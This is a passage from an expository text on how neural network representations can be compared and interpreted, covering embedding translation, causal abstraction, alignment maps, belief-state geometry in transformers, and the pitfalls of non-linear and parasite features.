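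If models arrange texts alike, it should be possible to translate between them without anchors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a system called vec2vec. It receives a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text appearing in both sets. One part of the system learns to translate embeddings, and another learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones. The translator is trained to produce embeddings that the other part classifies as real. It also has to preserve the similarities between texts, and translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original.

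Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings was the one for the same text. Between models with different underlying designs, it was for 82% to 100% of texts, compared with almost none without translation. They also report high scores for models that share a design, but those embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation.

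Success depended heavily on the setting. The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, success between models of different designs fell to between 1% and 60%, although the average cosine between a translated embedding and its target was still between 0.66 and 0.85. A high cosine doesn't guarantee success when thousands of records resemble one another. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, success ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, success fell from 91% to zero when they removed the requirement to preserve similarities, but it also fell to zero when they removed the requirement about translating there and back.

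The amount of data mattered too. Jha and colleagues reduced the number of embeddings from one of the two models:

| Embeddings | Pairwise similarities among them | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 1% |
| 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 92% |

Lässig needed only 45 similarities because he was choosing among ten known digits. A better method might need fewer than vec2vec does, so we can't infer the minimum from these numbers.

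As with Lässig's units, even a perfect translation only shows which points correspond. To find out what a text was about, we also need to run the second model on texts we understand. Jha and colleagues used this approach to recover some information from up to 80% of the emails in one test, given only their embeddings, so a leaked database of embeddings is a privacy risk.

### Coarse and fine agreement

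In several 2026 studies, researchers question how much structure image and language models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can appear more alike by chance. Some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated data when vectors have many dimensions. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every pair of layers across two models and report the best score. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, remeasured the similarity many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data normally reaches.

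The measures Gröger and colleagues corrected include centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full similarity matrices of two models. The correlation between image-language CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart the inputs are.

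Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,024 images, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include pictures that are only vaguely similar, because there is nothing closer. Among millions, its neighbours in the image model can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model can be captions about the same make of car. On average, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their neighbours with 1,024 pairs, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Two image models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% in the larger collections.

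When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, agreement stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the original experiment, and the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, measured broad categories. They tried longer captions in case short ones left out too much, but agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning benchmarks the newer ones no longer followed the original trend. Image and language models both seem to group cars with cars, but arrange them differently. If content depends on relations, the relations they share might determine the content "car", but probably not much about which car.

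More recent papers try to separate the kinds of agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares relations and distances separately at each scale, because CKA and shared neighbours differ both in scale and in whether they use distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders possible criteria from strong to weak and describes what two models share by listing the criteria they meet.

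This is close to what Yao and colleagues recommend. They argue that we can't say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until we know which changes of coordinates to ignore. If we ignore every invertible linear change, the hypothesis can become trivial. Suppose two models each represent 1,024 inputs as vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Unless some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, a linear map can turn one set exactly into the other, whatever the models have learned. If we ignore only rotations, reflections and shifts, the models must agree on every distance between vectors, which different models generally can't do.

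### The same geometry with a different function

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, tried to repair a damaged language model by restoring its geometry. He took a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, replaced all its layers between the input and output vocabularies with random ones, and trained the copy in three ways. One made the similarity matrices of its layers match the original's, another made its output probabilities match, and a third did both. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so 1 is the ideal ratio:

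| What the training matched | CKA with the original | Perplexity relative to the original | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrices | 0.999 | About 3,000,000 | About 0% |
| Outputs | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Han matched the similarity matrices only at the last token of each text but matched the outputs at every token. In an earlier experiment, he matched the outputs only at the last token, and perplexity remained more than 700 times too high. So some of the failure may come from training on too few tokens.

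The example network shows a more basic reason to expect it, though. Suppose we multiply H1 and H2 by −1 before they reach the second layer. This rotates the points for the first pair by 180 degrees, so every distance in the first layer stays the same and CKA with the original is exactly 1. But K3 now computes ReLU(−H1 − H2), which is always zero. If both pairs differ, K2 is 2, K4 is 1 and the other two units are 0, so Y is 2 − 0.99 = 1.01 and the network outputs "no" when it should output "yes". It gets four of the 16 inputs wrong.

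If we also reverse the signs of the weights from H1 and H2 to the second layer, all 16 answers are right again. The first layer's similarity matrix is the same in the working and broken networks because it contains only relations among that layer's activations. It leaves out how the next layer uses those activations, which is also part of the relational context of H1 and H2.

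## Can a summary keep the relations that give it meaning?

Han's similarity matrices left out how each layer uses the previous layer's activations. Another approach keeps those links. It groups a network's units into a few parts, drops most of the distinctions within each part, and records how the parts affect one another. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a simplification is accurate. It treats both the network and the simplified version as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing some variables from others.

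For the equality task, the example network has 13 units, including the inputs and the output, and 24 connections with non-zero weights. The circuit has seven variables and six connections. Geiger and colleagues prove that a simplification like this always breaks down into three operations. We remove some variables, here K1 to K4. We merge others, so that H1 and H2 become B1, and H3 and H4 become B2. We also merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as B2 = 0. The paths from the shapes to B1 and B2, and from there to the answer, remain.

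### Intervening and summarising in either order

Let τ be the function that turns a complete state of the network into a state of the circuit, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(circuit with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and then summarise the result. Or we can summarise first, by translating the intervention, and run the circuit. Both routes have to lead to the same state. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many published versions of causal abstraction are cases of one such equation, though they find no consensus about which version suits which situation.

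The simplest version is constructive abstraction. Each variable in the small model gets its own group of units, no unit belongs to two groups, and a separate rule computes each variable from its group. In the example, B2 is 1 if H3 and H4 are equal, and C is 1 if Y is zero or less.

We can test the equation with an interchange intervention. The base input is two squares followed by a circle and a square, (1, 1, 0, 1), for which the answer is "no". The source input is a circle and a square followed by two squares, (0, 1, 1, 1). We run the network on the base input, but set B2 to the value it has on the source input.

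On the source, H3 and H4 are both 0. On the base, the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), and overwriting H3 and H4 with the source's values makes it (0, 0, 0, 0). Every later activation is then 0 too, so the answer changes to "yes". In the circuit, B1 is 1 on the base and B2 is 1 on the source. C compares the two and outputs 1, which also means "yes".

Some interventions should not change the answer. Suppose both pairs are mixed, so the answer is "yes", and we change the second pair from circle then square to square then circle. H3 and H4 go from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but B2 stays at 0, so the circuit predicts the same answer. The network also gives that answer, because its later units use only the sum of H3 and H4.

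The network and circuit agree on all 256 combinations of base and source. We can tell without running each one, because H3 and H4 depend only on the second pair. Overwriting them therefore has the same effect as replacing those two shapes, and we already know that the network answers all 16 inputs correctly. In a trained network, a single unit often depends on all four objects, in which case a researcher has to run the tests.

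The agreement holds only for states that some input produces. No pair of shapes makes both H3 and H4 equal to 1, but if we set them both to 1, they are equal, so our rule gives B2 = 1. With two squares as the first pair, the circuit then predicts "yes", but Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is "no". Geiger and colleagues therefore let the rule be undefined for some states, and constructive abstraction doesn't cover interventions that put the network in states that no input produces.

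### How B2 comes to mean "same"

Once the inputs and the output have contents, B2's place in the circuit makes its value 1 mean "same". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the network inherits this content from the circuit. H3 and H4 together represent sameness because they have the causes and effects that the circuit assigns to B2. This is a causal role theory, but the small circuit specifies the role, so we need to list only six connections instead of all 24. The summary must therefore include the whole circuit, not just B2.

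### Groupings that break the match

Suppose we group H1 with H3 and H2 with H4. H1 and H3 are both 0 when the four shapes are all circles, and also when they are circle, square, circle, circle. The first pair matches in the first case but not in the second, so no rule can compute B1 from H1 and H3 alone.

We can also group the right units and merge the wrong values. Let D be 1 if H3 is positive and 0 otherwise, so that D only detects a square followed by a circle:

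| H3 and H4 | B2 | D | Answer if the first pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | no |

The first two states have the same value of D but lead to different answers. A circuit with D in place of B2 would give the same answer for both whatever gate we used, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, turn this into a general rule: we may merge values only if they have the same effect on the variables they cause. They also describe the reverse, merging values that respond in the same way to their own causes. In their example, a campaign can run either of two advertisements before 100 people vote. For some groups of voters, we can learn as much about which advertisements ran from the number of votes in favour as from the full list of votes, so the number is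 a sufficient statistic for the advertisements. But two lists with the same total could still have different consequences if one particular voter's choice mattered later, so we need the rule about effects to explain a network's answers.

### Changing the variables first

A trained network rarely has a separate group of units for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes AND:

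```
H1 = 0.94·X1 − 0.34·X2
H2 = 0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2
O  = H1 + H2 − 1.8
```

The answer is "true" if O is positive. This works for all four inputs, since O is 0.08 for (1, 1) and negative for the rest. A swap test contradicts the guess that H1 stores the first input and H2 the second. We run the network on the base input (0, 1), but replace H1 with its value from the source input (1, 1). If the guess were right, both inputs would now count as 1 and the answer would be "true". Instead, H1 becomes 0.60, H2 stays at 0.94, and O is −0.26, so the answer is "false".

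The guess fails because each unit mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the point (X1, X2) by 20 degrees, so we can rotate it back:

```
Z1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2
Z2 = 0.94·H2 − 0.34·H1
```

Z1 now equals X1 and Z2 equals X2. If we replace Z1 with its value from the source and rotate back, H1 and H2 become 0.60 and 1.28. O is then 0.08, and the answer is "true", as it should be.

A rotation re-expresses a network's activations without losing information, so it doesn't summarise them. A function that re-expresses activations so that we can look for a constructive abstraction of the result is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if we can find the algorithm this way, using a map from some permitted class. The choice of class matters because a theorem shows that, without limits on the map, nearly any network matches nearly any algorithm it is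 large enough to hold.

### Searching for the rotation

In distributed alignment search, a researcher proposes a small causal model and searches for it inside the network. Gradient descent leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of one layer's activations until interchange interventions on the rotated activations have the effects that the causal model predicts. The method assigns each variable in the causal model a subspace, a set of directions in the rotated space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with an extra subspace for activity that makes no difference to behaviour.

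The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the small model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in both.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on the equality task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that they had not seen in training. The table gives the accuracy for a small model with both equality relations, like our circuit, where guessing would get about 0.50:

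| How the variables correspond to the network | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 16 units, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| The nearest assignment to single units | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Best result from a search over groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The first layer contained the two relations, but no one had found separate groups of units that held them. Two dimensions per variable were enough for a score of 0.97. The search over groups covered only adjacent units, which may be why it did worse than the nearest assignment. Some other grouping might score higher than both. Geiger and colleagues computed all the scores on the same examples they used to find the rotations, and they report the best of three runs. The low scores in later layers probably mean that the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

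They then checked whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" also contained the identity of the first object. A second rotation within that subspace scored 0.51. The network had apparently discarded the objects' identities and kept only the relation between them.

The result for the language model BERT was different. The researchers trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". In the ninth layer they again found a perfect match, this time to a small model with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, and the relation between them appeared only in the rule they used to summarise the subspace.

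We can reproduce this in the example network by using X3 and X4 as the vehicle for B2, with the rule that B2 is 1 if they are equal. If the small model has no separate variables for the shapes, every interchange intervention still gives the predicted result, even though X3 and X4 haven't been combined at the input. A perfect score therefore shows that the summary has the right causes and effects, but not that the network itself does the summarising at that point.

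Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on untrained networks that answered at chance. No rotation helped when the hidden layers were small, but when the layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, the search found rotations that raised the accuracy. A good score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

### Histories with the same future

The equality task shows all four shapes at once, but a language model receives its input one token at a time. For sequences, we can merge two histories if nothing that comes later could reveal the difference between them.

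Suppose a machine reads circles and squares and has to answer "yes" when the number of squares so far is even and "no" when it is odd. Call two histories u and v equivalent if uw and vw get the same answer for every possible continuation w. This equivalence sorts the histories into Myhill–Nerode classes. This task has only two classes, even and odd, however long the histories get. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can do a yes-or-no task like this exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class.

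The classes also obey a version of the condition on causal abstraction. If x is the next shape, then

class(ux) = step(class(u), x)

We get the same result whether we add a shape to the history and then summarise, or summarise first and then take a step with the small machine. A square switches the class and a circle leaves it unchanged. This works for any such task. If we add a shape x to a history u, every continuation of ux is also a continuation of u, so equivalent histories remain equivalent when we add the same shape to both.

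Causal states extend the idea to random sequences. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) defines them by merging all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future:

past ~ past′ if P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

The causal states and the transitions between them form an ε-machine. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes it as the process's unique minimal machine in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Despite the name, the definition of a causal state involves only predictions, not interventions.

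Shai, Marzen and colleagues use a small example, the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three causal states, S0, S1 and SR, named after the digit that comes next:

```
S0  --0-->        S1
S1  --1-->        SR
SR  --0 or 1-->   S0
```

An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know the state, but can work out how likely each one is. This set of probabilities is a belief state. At the start, every state has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, the process was either in S0, which always produces a 0, or in SR, which does so half the time. It can't have been in S1. S0 is therefore twice as likely to have produced the digit, so the process is now in S1 with probability 2/3 and in S0 with probability 1/3. The other belief states follow in the same way:

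| Digits so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three digits are always enough to be certain, and from then on the observer needs to remember only one of three states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however long the history. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) notes that for other processes the uncertainty shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

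The table also shows why an observer can't keep only the prediction for the next digit. The chance of a 0 is 1/2 after no digits, after 10 and after 01. But if a 0 comes next, the chance of another 0 becomes 1/3 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. If we merged these histories, the summary and the next digit would no longer determine the next summary.

### Belief states in transformers

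In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks keep such belief states. They trained small transformers on random processes with known hidden states and calculated the ideal belief for every history. They then used linear regression to predict that belief from the residual stream, the activations at each token that every layer adds to in turn.

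In a process called Mess3, no history reveals the hidden state for certain, so there are infinitely many beliefs. They form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner for each hidden state. The regression recovered this fractal from a two-dimensional plane within the 64-dimensional activations. It still worked when Shai and colleagues fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

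Another process produces two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next digit. The distances between the points that the regression recovered matched the distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping distinctions that would only matter later. No single layer, including the last, contained them, but all the layers together did. Only the next digit matters by the end of the network, so it can discard the other distinctions by then.

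Histories with the same ideal belief produced clusters of activations rather than identical ones, and the regression merges them. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to update its predictions, so their results meet Harding's criterion of information but not yet the criterion of use. A hand-built transformer can solve the task that has 36 belief states without storing them linearly, so a network doesn't have to store them linearly. The processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the number of dimensions needed would exceed the size of the residual stream, so a language model could only keep a compressed version of the beliefs.

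Later work looks at what that version might be. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks also preserve the pairwise similarities between belief states when the best model of the data uses the mathematics of quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied data that come from several hidden processes at once. They combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens and nothing to mark the separate parts. A belief about all five together varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

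The trained transformer used about 10 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in its activations, where a joint code would need 135. Its layers had only 120 dimensions, but models with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why it didn't use a joint code. Separate codes lose nothing if the processes are independent given the tokens. When they weren't, the transformers still used separate codes early in training, made worse predictions as a result, and added dimensions later. Separate codes give the kind of modular description that B1 and B2 provide, but they leave out the correlations between the parts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) takes the same approach to interacting agents, calculating the geometry in advance and checking whether the network learns it.

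### Networks that share an interpretation

The summaries discussed so far group inputs or histories, whereas *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) groups networks. It defines an interpretation as a small causal model that abstracts the part of a network that does the task. An interpretation's implementations are all the ways of filling in the network's mechanisms that the interpretation would still fit. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and roughly equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

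One way to measure an interpretation's compression is by the distance between its two most different implementations. If the interpretation is a complete copy of the network, and only one way of matching the two is allowed, it has one implementation and its compression is zero. If it specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, almost any network that does the task implements it, and its compression is as large as it can be.

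In the example network, the last two weights are −0.99, but the circuit fits just as well with any value above −1 and up to 0. When exactly one pair matches, Y is 0.01 with the original weights and 1 if we change them to 0. These differences count towards the circuit's compression. They can also change the network's answers outside the task. If we add a triangle, coded as 2, the original network handles all the new combinations. With the last two weights at 0, it answers "no" to a circle and a square followed by a circle and a triangle, although the shapes differ in both pairs.

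Sun and Toneva prove that compression limits what we can learn by comparing activations. Write κ for the compression of an interpretation:

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations if both interpretations compress very little. If they compress a lot, the right-hand side of the bound is large however similar the activations are, so the interpretations could still differ widely. One of the error terms is the difference between the two models' outputs, so matching geometry isn't enough for the bound to imply that Han's broken language model is equivalent to the original.

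They also propose a test that doesn't require writing down the interpretation. They make variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the task. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of one should be no closer to the original, on average, than the other model is. The score is 1 when the variant is closer half the time and 0 when it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count them. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with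 earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. The test requires a researcher to know which components matter, and a high score shows only that two models work alike, not what their states represent.

### Near matches and mistakes

Large trained networks rarely match a small model perfectly, and an average score hides where they differ. For example, the network from earlier that misrepresents one kind of pair might treat a circle followed by a square as a match when this is the second pair. A quarter of the sources would then supply the wrong value of B2, and each of those would reverse the answer, so the original circuit would score 75%. A circuit with this exception written into B2 would score 100%.

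The second circuit scores higher, because under it the network makes no mistake about the pair. Any reason to prefer the original circuit, such as its simplicity, has to come from outside the equation that defines causal abstraction. A network that scores 75% on another task may be following the small model with some errors, or doing something else that happens to agree with it three times out of four.

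Belief states raise a different question about error. After a single 0 in the Zero-One-Random process, an ideal observer gives S1 a probability of 2/3, and the process is in S0 the other third of the time. The same geometry is compatible with two readings of the belief state's content. If the content is "the process is probably in S1", there is no error in the cases where the process is in S0. If it is "the process is in S1", the observer is wrong a third of the time, even though its reasoning is sound.

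Like the equality circuit, the three-state machine does not determine what its inputs represent. In the machine, SR is the state before an unpredictable digit, but the digits could record coin tosses or whether a light is on.

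## Is matching the network under interventions enough?

Putnam and Searle raised a version of this question long before anyone ran interchange interventions on a network. Putnam argued that if we allow any mapping between states, a rock runs any simple program. The rock is in a slightly different state at every moment, so if we label its first and third states A and its second state B, it has gone through the sequence A, B, A. Searle made a similar argument that a wall runs a word processor. In both cases, the program's structure comes entirely from the person who chooses the mapping.

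Causal abstraction is harder to satisfy than this, because the small model also has to predict what happens when we intervene. We can call the rock's states A and B without knowing what it would have done if it had started in B. But the result of the test still depends on which maps we allow between the network and the small model. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on the map may allow too many claims about representation, since what a state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system implements.

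### A map that supplies the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could all finite strings of text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, as transformers almost always do.
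- Someone who could set a layer's activations freely could make the network produce any of its possible answers.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

A made-up layer with two units shows how the proof works. We number the 16 arrangements of four shapes from 0 to 15, and the first unit holds the number of the input. The second unit is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and the rest of the network uses only this unit. The network has already finished comparing the shapes, so B2 (whether the second pair matches) doesn't affect what happens next, but we can still make B2 fit perfectly.

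We re-express each state as two numbers, Z1 and Z2, and assign Z1 to B2. When input n produces the state, we set both numbers to n. Each of them then identifies all four shapes, so we can work out B2 from Z1 alone. Now take a base input n and a different source input m. Replacing Z1 gives the combination (m, n), which no input produces, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. We work out what the equality circuit predicts, by comparing B1 for input n with B2 for input m, and choose activations that lead to that answer:

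| Z1 and Z2 | Number of cases | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | The input's number | The network's own answer |
| Different | 240 | An unused number from 16 to 255 | The circuit's prediction |

The unused numbers keep the map reversible. All 256 interchange interventions now give the result the circuit predicts, but the comparison between the two pairs happens in our table. The network only had to identify the input and be able to give either answer.

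Other algorithms fit this layer just as well. One compares the first shape with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. It gets all 16 inputs right because, like the original circuit, it outputs "yes" exactly when the number of squares is even. To make it fit, we only have to change the second unit in 128 of the 240 invented cases.

The general proof goes through the network layer by layer, giving each state a new code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. Interventions can mix these codes in only countably many ways, but uncountably many activations lead to each answer, so every mixture can be assigned an unused activation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

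The trick works only if the layer keeps all the information about its input. In the example network, four circles and two squares followed by two circles both produce all zeros in the first layer. The first and third shapes match in one case but not in the other, so no map can find the rival algorithm's first comparison in that layer. Identical activations for different inputs therefore limit which algorithms can fit a network. A language model almost never produces exactly the same activations for two prompts, so it lacks this protection.

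### Fitting networks that can't do the task

A map may exist even if training can't find it. To test whether training finds such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map. The first kept the original units, the second was linear, and the third was a neural network that can also run backwards. With linear maps, the equality relations were again hard to locate in the third layer, but with the non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. We would infer from the linear maps that the network had combined the two relations by the third layer, but not from the non-linear ones.

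Sutter and colleagues also tried networks that still had random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on the equality task, where guessing gets about 50%. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map for one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy. The object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations, so they suspect that their map was too small to use it.

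The second task is indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia language models of several sizes. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but they could also fit the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million. The fit was 100% at every size when the weights were random. The small trained models fitted less well than the random ones, possibly because training had made their activations less varied.

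A model that fails on every unaltered sentence can still get a perfect score for matching an algorithm that does the task correctly, if every swap in the test is between different inputs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. The match is possible because a reversible map has to preserve the network's answer only when the source and the base are the same input. If they differ, the swap can produce a combination that no input produces, and the map can send that combination to activations that lead to the right answer.

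As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a good fit. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout, even before the model was trained. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later, and linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. The linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, which seems like a good reason to prefer them. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

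This problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we assume something about how the network encodes information before we have looked, and we may miss variables encoded differently. If we allow any map, we can make any algorithm fit the network. If we allow only some non-linear maps, we have no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled it.

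### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead us. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with English grammar, in which a verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender. Imagine a language model with a unit G that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Nothing later in the model uses G. The model outputs "is" if a second unit, N, is negative and "are" if N is positive. Let N be −0.5 for every singular subject.

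Suppose we rotate the two units by 45 degrees:

```
Z1 = 0.71·G + 0.71·N
Z2 = 0.71·N − 0.71·G
```

We then run the model on "the man", but replace Z1 with its value for "the woman":

| State | G | N | Z1 | Z2 | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.06 | 0.35 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.06 | is |
| Base with the source's Z1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | are |

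In the other direction, putting the man's Z1 into the woman's state changes N to −1.5, and the verb is "is". Swaps between genders therefore behave as if Z1 recorded the subject's gender and that gender determined whether the verb was singular or plural.

Gender affects Z1, and Z1 affects the verb, but the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence raises Z1 and lowers Z2 by the same amount, so N stays the same. The swap changes only Z1, which gives N a value of 0.5, a value it has in neither sentence. If we copied the whole state from the "woman" sentence instead, the verb would still be "is".

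Sutter and colleagues call a variable like Z1 a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the two operate independently in the model. They admit that independence is hard to define for a network. They suggest it would be sufficient evidence to show either that the two properties are unrelated in the data or that moving along the first direction doesn't affect where the second changes the output.

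This is a problem for causal role theories of content. A list of Z1's causes and effects would include the right cause and the right effect, even though the cause doesn't bring about the effect in ordinary runs. The causal role that gives a state its content therefore has to include the path from cause to effect, and that path has to exist in the network when nobody intervenes.

A rotation needs fairly large differences to create a parasite. If G were only −0.1 or 0.1, no swap along a single rotated direction could change N by more than 0.1, and the verb would stay "is". A linear map that can also stretch and shear has no such limit, as we can see by writing out a swap of one coordinate:

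new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w

The direction r determines which difference between the inputs we measure, and w determines the direction in which we add it. For a rotation, r and w are the same. For other reversible linear maps, they can differ as long as r · w = 1. We can therefore measure the difference in gender with r = (1, 0) and add it mostly to number with w = (1, 5). The difference of 0.2 in G then raises N by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb becomes "are".

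Sutter and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map can create a parasite if both directions exist, inputs of the same kind are close enough together along the discriminative direction, and the inputs are far enough from the point where the output changes. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which even a rotation can create one.

### Parasites in trained models

They then looked for the gender variable in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences so that feminine subjects would lead to plural verbs. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 and 13 respectively, so restricting the map to rotations made little difference. Genuine subject-verb agreement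 was easier to control, with a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B.

Nobody would believe the models have the gender variable, because they don't produce "the woman are" in ordinary use, and a causal abstraction has to match runs without interventions too. Two-digit addition is a more worrying case. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, and it could plausibly have a variable that records whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If it does have this variable, running the model on the first sum with the carry from the second should make it answer 81 instead of 91.

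Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues could fit it with a slightly more flexible map, most clearly in layer 20. But they could also fit variables that make no sense, in which the carry changes the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, each with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A good fit for 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model carries a one in this way.

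The map had picked out a plane in activation space. Sutter and colleagues moved states to points across this plane and recorded the model's answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the answer changed along the other diagonal. For genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, the same direction could both separate the two kinds of input and change the answer.

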